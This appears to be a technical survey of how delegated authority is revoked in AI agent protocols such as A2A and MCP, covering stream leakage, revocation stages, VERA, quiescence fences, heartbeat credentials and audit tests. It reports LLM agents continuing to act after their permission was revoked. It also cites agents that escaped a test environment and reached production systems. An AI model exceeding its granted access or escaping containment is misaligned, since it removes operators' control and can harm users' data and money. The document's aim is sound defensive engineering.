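In A2A, a client can ask for a stream of updates instead of checking on a task repeatedly. Lotfi and colleagues list "SSE Post-Revocation Leakage" among their eleven flaws. SSE stands for server-sent events, a web format in which a server sends a series of messages over one open connection. They give this flaw only a line in a table and didn't model it formally, as they did with three of the others. But the specification's rules are enough to work out what could happen:

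1. At 14:00 the travel agent asks the booking agent to watch Lisbon fares and rebook the traveller if the price falls. The booking agent checks the token and opens a stream.
2. At 14:10 the traveller withdraws her permission.
3. At 14:11 the travel agent asks for the task's status in a new request. A2A requires the booking agent to authenticate and authorize every request, so if it has learned of the revocation, it refuses.
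4. At 14:30 the booking agent finds a cheaper flight and sends the new itinerary down the open stream. The travel agent has made no new request, so no rule calls for a check.

A2A requires the stream to close when the task completes, fails, or is cancelled or rejected, but it has no rule for closing the stream when the client loses access. A fare watch can run for weeks, so the exposure window could last that long even if the token expired after five minutes. The stream doesn't let the travel agent buy anything, but it can reveal where the traveller is going and when.

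The specification is inconsistent about whether a pause closes the stream. Under its rules for web connections, a stream closes when a task is interrupted, but its authorization rules recommend keeping the stream open while an agent waits for a credential from outside A2A.

Webhooks can also keep delivering updates after a token is revoked. A client can register a web address to which the agent sends updates, and A2A requires the agent to keep this setting until the task ends or somebody deletes it. The booking agent logs in to the travel agent's server to send these updates, so revoking the travel agent's token doesn't stop them. Once its token is revoked, the travel agent can't delete the webhook either, because that takes an authorized request. An honest program should therefore delete its webhooks and cancel its tasks before it gives up its token, but the seller can't count on a dishonest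 one to do this.

The seller can fix the stream without waiting for a new version of A2A, because no rule forbids closing a stream early. The booking agent could close each stream when the token that opened it expires, or immediately if it learns of a revocation. An honest client would then subscribe again with a fresh token. A2A requires the new stream's first message to contain the task's current state, so the client can catch up. For webhooks, A2A's maintainers should add loss of access to the list of events that end a webhook setting. Until they do, a seller can delete the setting itself and treat that as the explicit deletion the rule allows.

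### When is a revocation complete?

Liu and colleagues' study, a paper for a conference on distributed AI held from 29 November to 2 December 2026, examines what an issuer can truthfully claim after it sends a notice. It divides a revocation into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened | In the Lisbon example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The authorization server cancels the grant |
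| C1 | The notice is in a queue | The server prepares a signed notice |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged it | A program at the booking agent's data centre replies |
| C3 | The receiver has stored it | The notice is in that program's database |
| C4 | Every gateway has applied it | All eight booking servers confirm the block |
| C5 | Nothing more gets through | The payment records show no new charges |

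The *receiver* is a program that collects notices for a group of gateways and passes them on. For a revoked permission *e*, a set of gateways *G* and an observation period *W*, the researchers define completion as

Complete(*e*, *W*) = C0(*e*) ∧ [C4(*g*, *e*) ∧ C5(*g*, *e*, *W*) for every gateway *g* in *G*]

The formula omits stages C1 to C3 because they can show only progress, not completion. The paper proves this by comparing two cases. In the first, every gateway applies the revocation. In the second, the receiver stores the notice but can't reach one gateway, which then lets a purchase through. The records up to C3 are identical, so any program that reads only those records must give the same result in both cases. It will either wrongly report completion in the second case or fail to certify it in the first.

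To test this on real machines, the researchers used 16 rented servers. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent revocation notices to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. A firewall rule then blocked only the path from the second receiver to its own gateways. In each round, software tried 225 calls that would create a file or a database row if they got through. The researchers ran 30 rounds, each with normal delivery, the blocked path and a recovery:

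| Condition | Calls tried | Calls that got through | Files and rows created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | 6,750 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked path | 6,750 | 3,360 | 3,360 |
| Recovery | 6,750 | 0 | 0 |

During the fault, the second receiver acknowledged and stored every notice, so the revocation had reached C3. Its four gateways still accepted all 112 calls assigned to them in each round. A second set of 16 servers gave the same totals.

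The failure rate of 49.78% does not measure how often this happens in practice, because it is 112 divided by 225 and the researchers fixed both numbers before the test. The second set of servers shows only that the equipment behaved consistently. It is not surprising that a gateway keeps its old permission if no notice of the revocation reaches it. The more useful finding is that the issuer's delivery record looked the same in the normal and failed cases.

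A separate test used an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini that could choose its next step and had access to files and a database. The agent ran ten tasks twice under each condition, and the researchers revoked its permission after the first call. With normal delivery, the agent made 31 more calls in 17 of the 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. In the other three runs it stopped by itself, so those runs didn't test the block. When the notices reached the receivers but went no further, the agent made 344 more calls. All of them got through, and they changed files or data 145 times. The agent passed the check for a finished task in only 4 of 60 runs, so a more capable model might do more with the same access.

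The researchers also built a monitor that reports whether a revocation is complete, partial, uncertain or violated. If a gateway confirms the block after a forbidden call has got through, the verdict remains "violated". The revocation was complete in only one of eight test cases. A rule that treated C3 as completion was wrong about the other seven, and a rule that waited for every gateway's confirmation was wrong about five. The full definition classified all eight correctly, though the researchers wrote both the cases and the expected answers.

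The monitor's verdict covers only the gateways, calls and period that its operator lists in advance. If the seller leaves its ninth booking server off the list, the monitor can report that the revocation is complete while that server still accepts the token. To use this definition, the seller would need an up-to-date list of verifiers, a confirmation from each one, and a separate check for new charges in its payment records. The monitor also relies on the issuer's own evidence for stages C0 to C2.

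Keycloak and the receivers worked as intended in the blocked test, so better delivery from the issuer wouldn't have helped. Polling the issuer wouldn't have recovered the notice either, because a pushed notice leaves the issuer's queue once the receiver acknowledges it. The repair has to start from the missing confirmations, so if four gateways haven't replied within ten seconds, the issuer or receiver should try another route and alert the operator. Tokens with a five-minute lifetime would also have limited the fault, because a gateway that can't receive notices can still check a token's expiry against its own clock.

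## Withdrawing authority that has been passed on

Even if every verifier refuses the travel agent's token, work the agent has already started may continue. It may have obtained separate tokens for other agents, which keep working after the first one stops. It may have queued a purchase for midnight. An airline may have approved a reservation that can become a ticket without further authorization. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that jobs like these may never check the original token again.

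Cancelling the task may not stop the purchase either. In both MCP and A2A, cancellation is cooperative, so a successful reply shows only that the other agent accepted the request or tried to stop.

South describes revocation as a largely unsolved problem for tokens that services check offline, because a user has no clear way to revoke tokens that the first agent has already passed on. As a stopgap, South suggests limiting each token to a fixed number of operations. This helps only if the services share a count of the operations used. Otherwise, a token limited to ten ticket purchases could be used to make 80 through eight servers.

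### A booking agent with two principals

Suppose the trip to Lisbon is partly for work. The traveller (R1) has authorised her travel agent (A), and her employer (R2) has authorised the company's travel-office agent (B). Both have passed authority to the same booking agent (C), and the travel agent has also asked a hotel agent (D) to find a room:

R1 → A, R2 → B, A → C, B → C, A → D

R1 and R2 are *roots*, meaning their authority doesn't come from anyone else in the graph. Each arrow is one delegation. Assume an agent may work as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a root.

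| Delegation withdrawn | Agents that a root can still reach | Agents that must stop |
|---|---|---|
| R1 → A | B, C | A, D |
| R2 → B | A, C, D | B |
| Both | None | A, B, C, D |

Combining the first two results gives A, B and D, which misses C, the booking agent. Each calculation leaves C active because it still counts the path the other removes. This can happen if the traveller and her employer react to the same security alert and two servers work from the same original graph. A server that handled the orders one after the other would avoid the mistake, because once R1 → A is removed, withdrawing R2 → B stops both B and C.

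### VERA: withdrawing one delegation

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that agent software should revoke delegations, not whole agents or tokens. For a set *R* of withdrawn delegations in a graph *G*, the agents that must stop are

stopped(*R*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ *R*)

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents that a root can reach, and the backslash means "without". The formula applies all the withdrawals together, so its result includes C.

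Two simpler methods fail in this example. A *tree cascade* stops an agent and everything below it, so withdrawing R1 → A would also stop C, which still works for the employer. A cascade that follows only one organisation's records would stop A but not reach D if another company runs the hotel agent.

VERA lets a verifier check the result without asking a central server at that moment:

1. The organisation that runs the delegating agent signs each delegation. The organisation that runs the receiving agent adds it to a signed list of all the delegations that agent has accepted.
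2. To withdraw a delegation, the first organisation signs an order that names it and adds the order to a log.
3. The verifier receives a list of agents that must stop and a list of survivors. Each survivor comes with an unbroken signed path from a root, and each stopped agent with its complete list of accepted delegations.
4. The verifier checks that the two lists together match a signed roster of all the agents.

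After the traveller withdraws R1 → A, the path R2 → B → C proves that C still has authority. The hotel agent's list contains only A → D, and A has lost its authority. Without the complete lists, a dishonest organisation could stop C by leaving B → C out of the evidence.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had received authority from more than one other agent. They then simulated 1,960 single withdrawals. The tree cascade stopped the right set of agents in 35.7%, and the cascade limited to one organisation did so in 49.0%. In 320 cases where an agent had another source of authority, the tree cascade always stopped the agent and VERA never did.

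VERA also scored 1,960 out of 1,960, but this result was guaranteed because VERA's own formula defined the right answer. The 20 runs of each combination were deterministic repeats, so the test probably covered only about 98 different withdrawals.

The researchers tried 39,991 sets of two to four simultaneous withdrawals in randomly generated graphs. Adding up the results of the separate withdrawals missed at least one agent in 21.25% of cases on average. That rate depends on how they built the graphs and could be much lower in real systems.

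Evidence from real programs is mixed. The researchers found 47 graphs in 28 third-party LangGraph applications, and 31 of them had a step that could follow more than one other step. But these graphs show the order of steps, not who authorised whom. Of the 47 graphs, 29 contain loops, which VERA's model doesn't allow. The proposed remedy is to treat each pass through a loop as a separate event, but the researchers replayed only the 18 graphs without loops.

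The computation time seems acceptable. For 2,000 agents, calculating which ones must stop took 2.15 milliseconds and checking the proof took 464 milliseconds. A verifier does this work once per revocation, not on every call.

VERA leaves delivery to other software, so a gateway that never receives the order will keep accepting the hotel agent. VERA also relies on organisations being honest about the delegations their agents have accepted. Because one path is enough in VERA's model, it would need a different formula to represent a booking that requires approval from both the traveller and her employer.

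### Whose card the booking agent may charge

VERA correctly leaves the booking agent running, but that agent may still have a purchase queued on the traveller's own card. If it completes the purchase, it will spend her money while citing the employer's permission as its reason for being active.

Zhu and Wang address this with *root-scoped quiescence*, a procedure for establishing that one root's old permission can't cause any new effect. Each job records every set of roots that would be enough to authorise it and which set it is using now. If either the traveller (R1) or the employer (R2) could authorise a fare, the sets are {R1} and {R2}. If the job is using {R1} when the traveller withdraws, the software may switch it to {R2} in a single recorded step, as long as the operation stays the same and its possible effects don't grow. The employer's permission is enough for a fare on the company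 card but not for one on the traveller's card, so a purchase on the traveller's card has to stop. A job that needs both roots, {R1, R2}, also has to stop.

When the traveller withdraws, the procedure has five steps:

1. A ledger retires her current authorization, and from then on nobody can issue new authority under it.
2. Every service where an action could become final installs a *fence*, a rule that rejects any later attempt under the retired authorization.
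3. Each service goes through the tokens, queued jobs, reservations and timers it still holds. It closes each one, switches it to another root, or records that it accepted the action before the fence.
4. The services match every job sent from one to another with exactly one acceptance, rejection or expiry.
5. A verifier combines their signed reports into a verdict.

The matching in step 4 is necessary because accurate reports can still miss a purchase in transit. The travel agent's service may report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends the purchase job, and the booking service may report an empty incoming queue just before the job arrives.

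The verdict is "quiescent" if the evidence is complete, "not quiescent" if the verifier knows of live work, and "indeterminate" if something is missing or contradictory. A missing report never counts as a success, however long the verifier waits. Even after a "quiescent" verdict, agents may still be working for the employer, and the traveller doesn't get a refund for a ticket bought before the fence.

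Zhu and Wang's experiment isolates what the fence does. A separate process scheduled an action, and the researchers then tried different ways of stopping it:

| What the researchers did | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Went through both times |
| Retired the authorization, no fence | 1 | Went through |
| Retired the authorization and installed a fence | 2 | Rejected both times |

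The fence also held after a restart and against a process that had loaded an out-of-date copy of the ledger. These runs were among 17 test cases, all of which ended as the researchers had specified in advance. A separately written checker then rejected all 44 records that they had deliberately falsified. However, the services were local stand-ins, with no MCP server, A2A agent or airline involved, and the paper gives no timings.

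The proof that a "quiescent" verdict is safe depends on nine assumptions. The hardest to meet in practice is having a complete list of the services and channels that the traveller's authority could reach. If one old airline system can't install a fence or report its outstanding jobs, the verdict may stay "indeterminate" forever. That verdict is accurate but not very useful, and it would probably be the usual one on the open internet. A single company that controls its own queues and payment systems has a much better chance of getting a useful verdict.

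### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, takes a simpler approach, in which a child agent's credential works only while its parent keeps signing short messages called heartbeats. Nobody has to send a revocation notice, because the parent only has to stop. At intervals of Δ seconds, the parent produces

epoch = ⌊time / Δ⌋
heartbeat = Sign(parent's heartbeat key, Hash(parent's public key, epoch))

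To log in, the child signs a random number from the verifier together with a recent heartbeat. The verifier checks both signatures and confirms that the child's credential names this parent. It accepts the heartbeat only if

current epoch − heartbeat's epoch ≤ *W* / Δ

where *W* is the greatest permitted age. The verifier needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it can do this without a network connection. The exposure window is at most *W* + Δ + ε, where ε is the error between the two clocks. With the recommended 10-second interval and a 30-second maximum age, that comes to 40 seconds plus the clock error.

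In one test, Deochake shut down the parent of five agents based on GPT-4o mini, and the agents kept calling tools. With ordinary one-hour OAuth tokens, they made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds of the test. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. In another test, shutting down the root of a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. Both cutoffs were within the 20-second limit for the settings used. On five tasks, the extra checks added 0.71% to the total time.

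Deochake's headline 90-fold reduction in exposure comes from comparing 40 seconds with the full lifetime of a one-hour token that nobody revokes. Compared with a five-minute token, the reduction is 7.5-fold, which is still useful.

With heartbeats, verifiers cannot tell an interruption from a revocation. If the traveller's laptop signs the heartbeats, closing it for the night stops the overnight fare watch in less than a minute, so a server would have to sign for her. Ordinary packet loss is a smaller problem. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats, verifiers wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. Four losses in a row would explain refusals in only about 0.01% of attempts, so most of the refusals probably came from agents that missed their first heartbeat. A parent can also sign heartbeats in advance to cover gaps, but these stay usable after the parent stops signing. Three would lengthen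 the exposure window by up to 30 seconds.

The design has a more serious weakness when a parent wants to stop just one child. In Deochake's method, the parent stops sending heartbeats to that child. But all of a parent's children use the same heartbeat, which doesn't identify its recipient. If the travel agent cut off the hotel agent, the hotel agent could copy a current heartbeat from the booking agent and keep operating. In one of the suggested distribution methods, agents forward heartbeats to each other. Adding the child's identifier to the signed text would fix this, but the parent would then have to sign a separate heartbeat for each child.

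In deeper chains, the published verification procedure checks only the immediate parent's heartbeat. If an implementer copied it exactly, the travel agent could keep signing heartbeats for the hotel agent even after R1 stopped supporting the travel agent. Deochake notes elsewhere that the number of signature checks grows with the depth of the hierarchy, which suggests that a verifier should check every level.

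Each agent in the model has one parent. The booking agent could presumably hold two credentials, one tied to A's heartbeat and one to B's, but Deochake didn't test that. If a thief copies a parent's heartbeat key, verifiers need a new key from the network, so the offline guarantee no longer holds. Deochake therefore assumes that parents keep these keys in secure hardware.

### Checking every parent token

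Subramanian and Sengupta suggest that every delegated token include a reference to its parent token. When the booking agent asks to buy a ticket, the service checks its token, then the travel agent's, and so on up to the traveller's original grant. It refuses the purchase if any of these tokens has been revoked. In their holiday example, this gives the user an emergency stop, because revoking the coordinating agent's token makes every token below it fail at the next check.

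This method handles the graph with two roots without VERA's calculation. The booking agent holds one token from A and another from B, and the service checks whichever one it presents. After the traveller withdraws, the token from A fails and the one from B still works. If both principals withdraw, both tokens fail, and nobody has to work out which agents are affected. The token also shows whose authority the booking agent is using, which an ordinary A2A connection loses after one step.

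The drawback is that the method depends on the network. If each lookup takes 50 milliseconds and the service makes them in turn, three parent tokens add 150 milliseconds to every call. If four issuers are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all four are available only 99.6% of the time. A service that refused unverifiable requests would turn away about four valid ones in every thousand. The method also has the same privacy problem as token introspection, at every issuer in the chain. Subramanian and Sengupta offer the idea as one of several design options and report no measurements.

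The check also does not stop a purchase that a service has accepted but not yet completed, unless the service checks the chain again before it charges the card.

A related design, in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), replaces the many issuers with one ledger. It is meant for agents that rewrite or copy themselves. If an agent with a $100 budget splits into two copies and each inherits its permissions, together they can spend $200. The ledger therefore divides the remaining budget between the copies. Before every protected action, a gateway checks the agent's full ancestry against a list of revoked ancestors, so it blocks a revoked agent's copy at the next attempted action even if the copy was offline during the revocation.

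The prototype made all 32 planned decisions correctly through each of two software interfaces. However, its design allows each agent only one parent, so it can't represent the booking agent.

### Choosing between the four

| Design | Time until the last refusal | Offline use | Needless interruption | What participants must implement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERA | Depends on how fast the order arrives | Yes, for orders already received | Low; agents with another path continue | Signed delegations and acceptance lists, a revocation log, proof checks |
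| Root-scoped quiescence | No fixed limit | Fences work locally; the verdict needs every report | Low if another root can authorise the work | A ledger, fences, inventories of unfinished work, signed reports |
| Heartbeats | About 40 seconds at recommended settings | Yes, with a stored key and a good clock | High if the parent loses its connection | Regular signing by parents, proofs from children, checks by services |
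| Parent-chain checking | The next checked call | No | High if any issuer is unavailable | Parent references in tokens, and a status service at every issuer |

The four designs solve different parts of the problem, so a company could reasonably combine them. Heartbeats suit a large group of agents inside one company, where a single operator controls the parents and the clocks. Parent-chain checking seems better for a purchase that involves several companies, because a short delay does less harm than a fraudulent ticket. VERA is more useful to an operator who has to know which agents a withdrawal affects, for example before shutting down a supplier.

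Fences are worth having with any of them. A ticket seller can check permission again immediately before it charges a card without the full quiescence procedure, and this check alone would stop the purchase queued for midnight.

### No protocol has adopted any of them

None of the five protocols requires revocation. Liu and colleagues converted two A2A traces, containing eight delegations in total, to VERA's data format. This shows that a developer could record A2A delegations in that format, but A2A agents don't produce the signed lists that VERA needs.

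MCP could adopt heartbeats through OAuth, since Deochake's version adds three fields to an ordinary access token. It also extends the token's lifetime to as much as 24 hours, because the heartbeat is supposed to control access. An MCP server that didn't recognise the new fields would keep accepting the token until it expired, even after the heartbeats stopped. While servers are adding support for these fields, issuers should keep token lifetimes short as well as using heartbeats.

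Several Internet-Drafts address parts of this problem. Under *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026), a child's token can't outlive its parent's and carries the identifiers of the tokens above it, which a service would need to check the parent chain. That draft was due to expire on 27 September 2026. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (July 2026) proposes real-time cascading revocation on top of OAuth token exchange. In their gateway study, Liu and colleagues mention two more OAuth proposals, AAP and DAAP, that deal with invalidating the credentials of an agent's descendants.

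None of these drafts is a standard, and any that relies on a cascade will have to specify what the cascade cancels. The booking agent can keep working for the employer if the cascade cancels only the tokens that came from the travel agent, but the employer's booking also stops if it cancels every agent below the travel agent.

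## Deciding who enforces each check, and testing that they do

Engineers disagree about whether the people who write the protocol or the companies that use it should decide if the employer's booking survives the cascade. Some want mandatory rules on registration, verification and revocation, while others think a protocol should carry messages and leave questions of trust to each deployment.

### The argument for mandatory rules

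Each company in a chain can assume that another one is doing the checking. The travel agent's developer trusts the marketplace to know who owns the booking agent, and the marketplace trusts the registry it copied the entry from. The ticket seller relies on the authorization server to expire tokens, while that server's operator expects the seller to check whether a token is still valid. Even if all of them follow every MUST, the traveller's card can still pay for a stranger's flight. Naming a responsible party isn't enough either. AgentThread counted 32 gaps, and 18 of them had an owner but no mechanism in the software kit.

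An individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) argues that mandatory rules would let companies with no prior relationship rely on each other's checks. Its premise is that many agent platforms have their own encryption and permissions, but no common baseline for identity, delegation and revocation between organisations.

Without a baseline, each pair of companies makes its own arrangements. According to AGNTCY, a company that wants to call a partner's agent registers a client at the partner's authorization server, exchanges a secret and maintains it, and repeats this for every partner and every agent. A travel company with five agents and 40 airline partners would have 200 registrations. If the employee who managed them left on bad terms, the company would have to replace 200 secrets under 40 partners' procedures.

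But a MUST doesn't write the code, and MCP's official kit failed its test on tool output despite a mandatory rule.

A universal rule also has to suit everyone who must follow it. If verifiers had to check every token with the issuer, a ticket inspector's handheld reader would stop working in a tunnel with no signal. A hobbyist who publishes train times would have to build a revocation system to protect public information.

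Mandatory rules can also become obsolete when a protocol changes. If MCP's maintainers had responded to the session-close problem in 2025 by requiring servers to revoke a credential whenever its session closed, that rule would now apply to nothing, because the July 2026 revision removed sessions. A rule about the outcome, such as refusing a withdrawn permission within a stated time, would still apply.

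### What A2A's maintainers leave undefined

A2A's text on authorization shows how the other camp divides the work of enforcing checks. When the booking agent needs more authority, for example to buy a more expensive fare, it pauses its task in the `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` state, and the request goes up the chain to the traveller, as in the air miles example.

A2A standardises the request for permission, but according to its working draft, which AGNTCY quotes, the protocol "does not define the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the resulting decision or credential. The meaning of the permission MUST come from the agent's implementation, the credential's issuer or an A2A extension. Pausing for the request MUST NOT itself count as permission.

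This passage lists three parties that could do the job but doesn't rank them. The booking agent's developer might treat an approval as valid for the whole task when the issuer meant it to last ten minutes. The traveller can't tell which of these definitions applies to her card.

A2A does require an agent to check authorization on every operation, before any search that could reveal whether somebody else's task exists. Each agent's owner decides where the authorization boundaries lie.

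AGNTCY's August 2026 account calls this division deliberate. To fill the gap, a developer needs a verifiable identity for the agent and permissions tied to one task, and A2A supplies neither. A task has no structured statement of its purpose. The traveller's instruction to "get me to Lisbon cheaply" is ordinary prose, which helps a person decide whether to approve a fare, but a payment service can't check a charge against it. AGNTCY offers its own identity system, so it benefits if A2A leaves room for one. Still, its description of the missing fields is accurate, and A2A's maintainers couldn't fix the problem by changing a SHOULD to a MUST.

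Deployments also differ in ways that no protocol committee can foresee. A bank may have a legal duty to record who approved each payment, while a timetable service may have good reason not to identify its users. One company may already manage its staff accounts in Microsoft Entra and another in Okta, and neither wants to maintain a second staff list. Xiong and colleagues argue that policy controls belong closer to an organisation's own code and workflows than to a network specification. Their example is AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that an agent reads before it starts. For security, a better example of local policy is a gateway that refuses forbidden calls, because a model can misread or ignore an instruction but can't override the gateway.

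Local policy puts outsiders at a disadvantage. A traveller can't inspect the ticket seller's gateway, and a small travel company can't negotiate with every airline. The approach also assumes that existing login systems can support it. In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) warned the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that people and agents expect finely detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing.

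### Profiles that bind whoever declares them

A possible compromise is a *profile*, a set of optional rules that bind anyone who claims to follow them. The ticket seller could declare on its agent card that it refuses a token within 60 seconds of its revocation and closes any stream the token opened. If it then accepted a revoked token for five minutes, it would have broken a rule rather than ignored advice. The hobbyist with the train times would declare nothing and still conform to A2A.

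MCP's `iss` check on authorization servers already works this way, because clients can't skip it once a server advertises the field.

A2A can support profiles through extensions. An agent lists an extension's web address on its card, the client activates the extension with a header, and the extra data travels in the message's metadata. An extension MUST NOT let anyone bypass the agent's main security controls.

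AGNTCY proposes two additions that could use this machinery. In the first, the travel agent would declare which skill it wants and which actions and resources it expects the work to involve. The booking agent could use the declaration to refuse work but never to grant access, since otherwise a fraudster could gain authority just by declaring it.

The second is a task authorization profile. An approval would produce a signed object that permits one agent to take particular actions for one task. The object would expire quickly, limit how the permission can be passed on, and require proof that the agent holds the right key. In AGNTCY's sample, the object permits a restart of one named service. For the traveller, it might permit buying one fare on one card. AGNTCY's software doesn't issue such objects yet, and its working group is still writing the profile. Developers would also need to connect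 AGNTCY's approval prompts to A2A's paused state. MCP's optional Tasks extension calls its similar state `input_required`, so a chain that crosses both protocols could show one decision under two names.

AGNTCY cites an OpenAI security evaluation to show why authority should belong to a task. Agents told to solve a benchmark escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case only partly supports the argument. Binding tokens to a task would have made any credentials the agents found less useful, but it wouldn't have stopped the escape, because the agents got out through a flaw rather than by using authority anyone had given them.

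Fraudsters can leave profiles out, which is a serious weakness. AGNTCY considers it an advantage that agents without the declared-operation extension ignore it and carry on as before. This makes adoption easier, but it also lets Lisbon Flight Desk avoid every commitment by declaring none. The travel agent's owner therefore needs a local rule against sending passport numbers to agents that lack the right profile. The card also needs a signature, or a marketplace could delete the declaration. If each airline wrote its own profile, companies would again have to make arrangements in pairs.

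The protocol should probably require a short list of outcomes, leave stricter promises to profiles, and leave decisions about who may do what to local control. A2A's maintainers could start by requiring every card to state the maximum time the agent may keep accepting a token after it is revoked. "Until it expires" would be a valid answer. The hobbyist would have to add one line to the card, and the travel agent could send its passport numbers to a different agent if the stated time were too long.

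### What NIST asks for

NIST's advice is mainly for organisations that deploy agents, not for protocol authors. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at NIST's cybersecurity centre, which builds example systems from commercial products and existing standards. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

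NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August, draws on those responses. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it, so that an agent never uses a person's password. It also recommends replacing static keys with narrowly scoped tokens for a named service, and using DPoP to make stolen tokens harder to use. Companies can already do all of this under their own policies, before any protocol requires it.

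The post expresses doubt about asking a person to approve everything. Attackers have got into accounts by sending so many login prompts that the owner eventually accepts one, and an agent that prompts often can train its user to click "allow" in the same way. This is a problem for A2A's chain of paused tasks, which ends with a person clicking a button to give approval. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a set of actions in advance, as one way to reduce the number of prompts.

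*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series, was published on 27 October. As a blog post, it can guide a purchasing department but doesn't oblige a supplier to do anything.

NIST's token guidelines are more authoritative. The August post described them as a draft, but NIST (2026) published the final version on 15 September. They recommend how US agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). A buyer could use them as a baseline for revocation, but they cover cloud logins in general and don't specify what should happen to an A2A stream.

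According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agent identity project doesn't aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may. The project could therefore help the traveller's employer control its own travel-office agent, but it won't establish whether her travel program should trust Lisbon Flight Desk. NIST also acknowledges that consumer services are harder to protect, because a company may be unable to distinguish an agent from the customer whose password it uses.

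### Adopted and individual drafts at the IETF

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and a draft can look official long before anybody has agreed to it. When an IETF working group adopts a draft, the group takes charge of the text, but the draft is still not a standard. Working-group drafts have file names that begin with "draft-ietf", while individual drafts normally have an author's name in place of "ietf".

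One adopted draft, by Kasselman and colleagues and now called draft-ietf-wimse-aims, is specifically about agent identity. The working group on workload identity (WIMSE) had adopted it by 9 September 2026. It explains how to apply existing standards such as OAuth to agents and doesn't define a new protocol. The last version before adoption, from July, had an intended status of Informational. If the group keeps that status, the finished document won't be an internet standard.

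SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates* is therefore overstated. According to this security vendor's blog post, the March version "mandates" credentials bound to a key and requires exactly one identifier per agent. But that version was an individual draft, and the IETF had not issued any instruction to agents.

Other adopted drafts cover parts of the problem. WIMSE's Workload Identity Credentials draft defines certificates and tokens that tie a program's identity to its key. In July the draft was in the group's final review, and according to the IETF minutes, the remaining comments were about details. The OAuth group has adopted Client ID Metadata Documents, which MCP already recommends, and Transaction Tokens, which carry information about a request through a chain of calls inside one organisation's systems.

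Several proposals are still individual drafts. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines OAuth extensions to cover consent and delegation through several agents. Bu (2026) proposes requirements for binding a session and a delegation to the right party. A supplier that advertises compliance with either draft is following a proposal, not an agreed standard.

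The IETF has moved more slowly on agent protocols themselves. At its July meeting in Vienna, participants strongly supported forming a working group on agent communication but not its proposed scope, so the chairs moved the discussion to a mailing list, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*. The organisers' IETF slides had already left agent identity to the WIMSE working group and discovery to DAWN, another proposed group. The IETF reviewed DAWN's charter at the same meeting but did not adopt it, despite 12 related drafts, according to Hayes's *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support*. That left agent registries without a working group, although agent identity had WIMSE.

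### Ten tests for a buyer or auditor

A buyer can't wait for these groups to finish, and a supplier's declaration is unproven until somebody tests it. The ten tests below need a test installation, two domains that the tester owns, a few test accounts and the supplier's written permission. It is better to run the name test on a private copy of the registry software than to try to take a real company's name in public. The buyer should agree time limits with the supplier beforehand, such as 60 seconds for revocation.

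| Test | Who must enforce it | What the tester does | Passing result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register a name one doesn't own | Registry | Applies for a name under a test domain from an account that doesn't control the domain | The registry refuses and lists nothing | The official MCP Registry's publishing rules; local policy at other registries |
| Alter a signed card | Client | Changes one character of the agent's address and keeps the old signature | The client rejects the card before its model reads it | An A2A recommendation |
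| Swap the key | Client | Signs the altered card with a new key and points `jku` to that key | The client rejects the unknown key | Local policy in A2A; a mandatory rule in ANP, where the key must match the DID |
| Let a domain proof lapse | Registry | Deletes the DNS record, waits, then adds one with a different key | The registry flags the entry within the agreed time, and the new key alone doesn't clear the flag | Local policy |
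| Use a token at the wrong service | Server that receives the token | Sends a seat-map token to the booking service | The server refuses, and no booking appears | A mandatory MCP rule, if the server uses authorization |
| Replay a token from another machine | Server that receives the token | Copies a working token to a second computer without the private key | The server refuses | Local policy |
| Close a session and reuse the token | Authorization server and receiving server | Signs out, then repeats a call with the old token | The server refuses, unless the user allowed that work to continue | Local policy |
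| Revoke during a stream | Agent that sends the stream | Withdraws permission, then changes a fare | The stream closes within the agreed time, and the new fare never arrives | Local policy |
| Revoke a middle agent | Authorization servers and every receiving service | Revokes the booking agent, then has the payment agent attempt a charge for it | The charge fails, while the payment agent's work for another customer continues | Local policy |
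| Cut off the status service | Server that receives the token | Blocks the server's connection to the authorization server, then tries a purchase and a timetable query | Once stored answers have expired, the purchase fails, the query succeeds and the operator gets an alert | Local policy |

Only the wrong-service test checks a MUST in MCP's core rules. With small changes, two other tests would check mandatory A2A rules. If the tester signs a card with a key that the client knows is revoked, A2A requires the client to refuse the card. After revoking permission during a stream, the tester can also send a new request with the old token, and an agent that knows of the revocation must refuse the request.

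The last column determines what the buyer can do about a failure. If a server accepts a token meant for another service, the buyer can report a violation of MCP and expect a fix. If the server accepts a copied token from a second computer, the supplier can truthfully reply that MCP allows bearer tokens. A buyer who wants copied tokens rejected has to write that into the contract, along with the responsible party and any time limit that applies.

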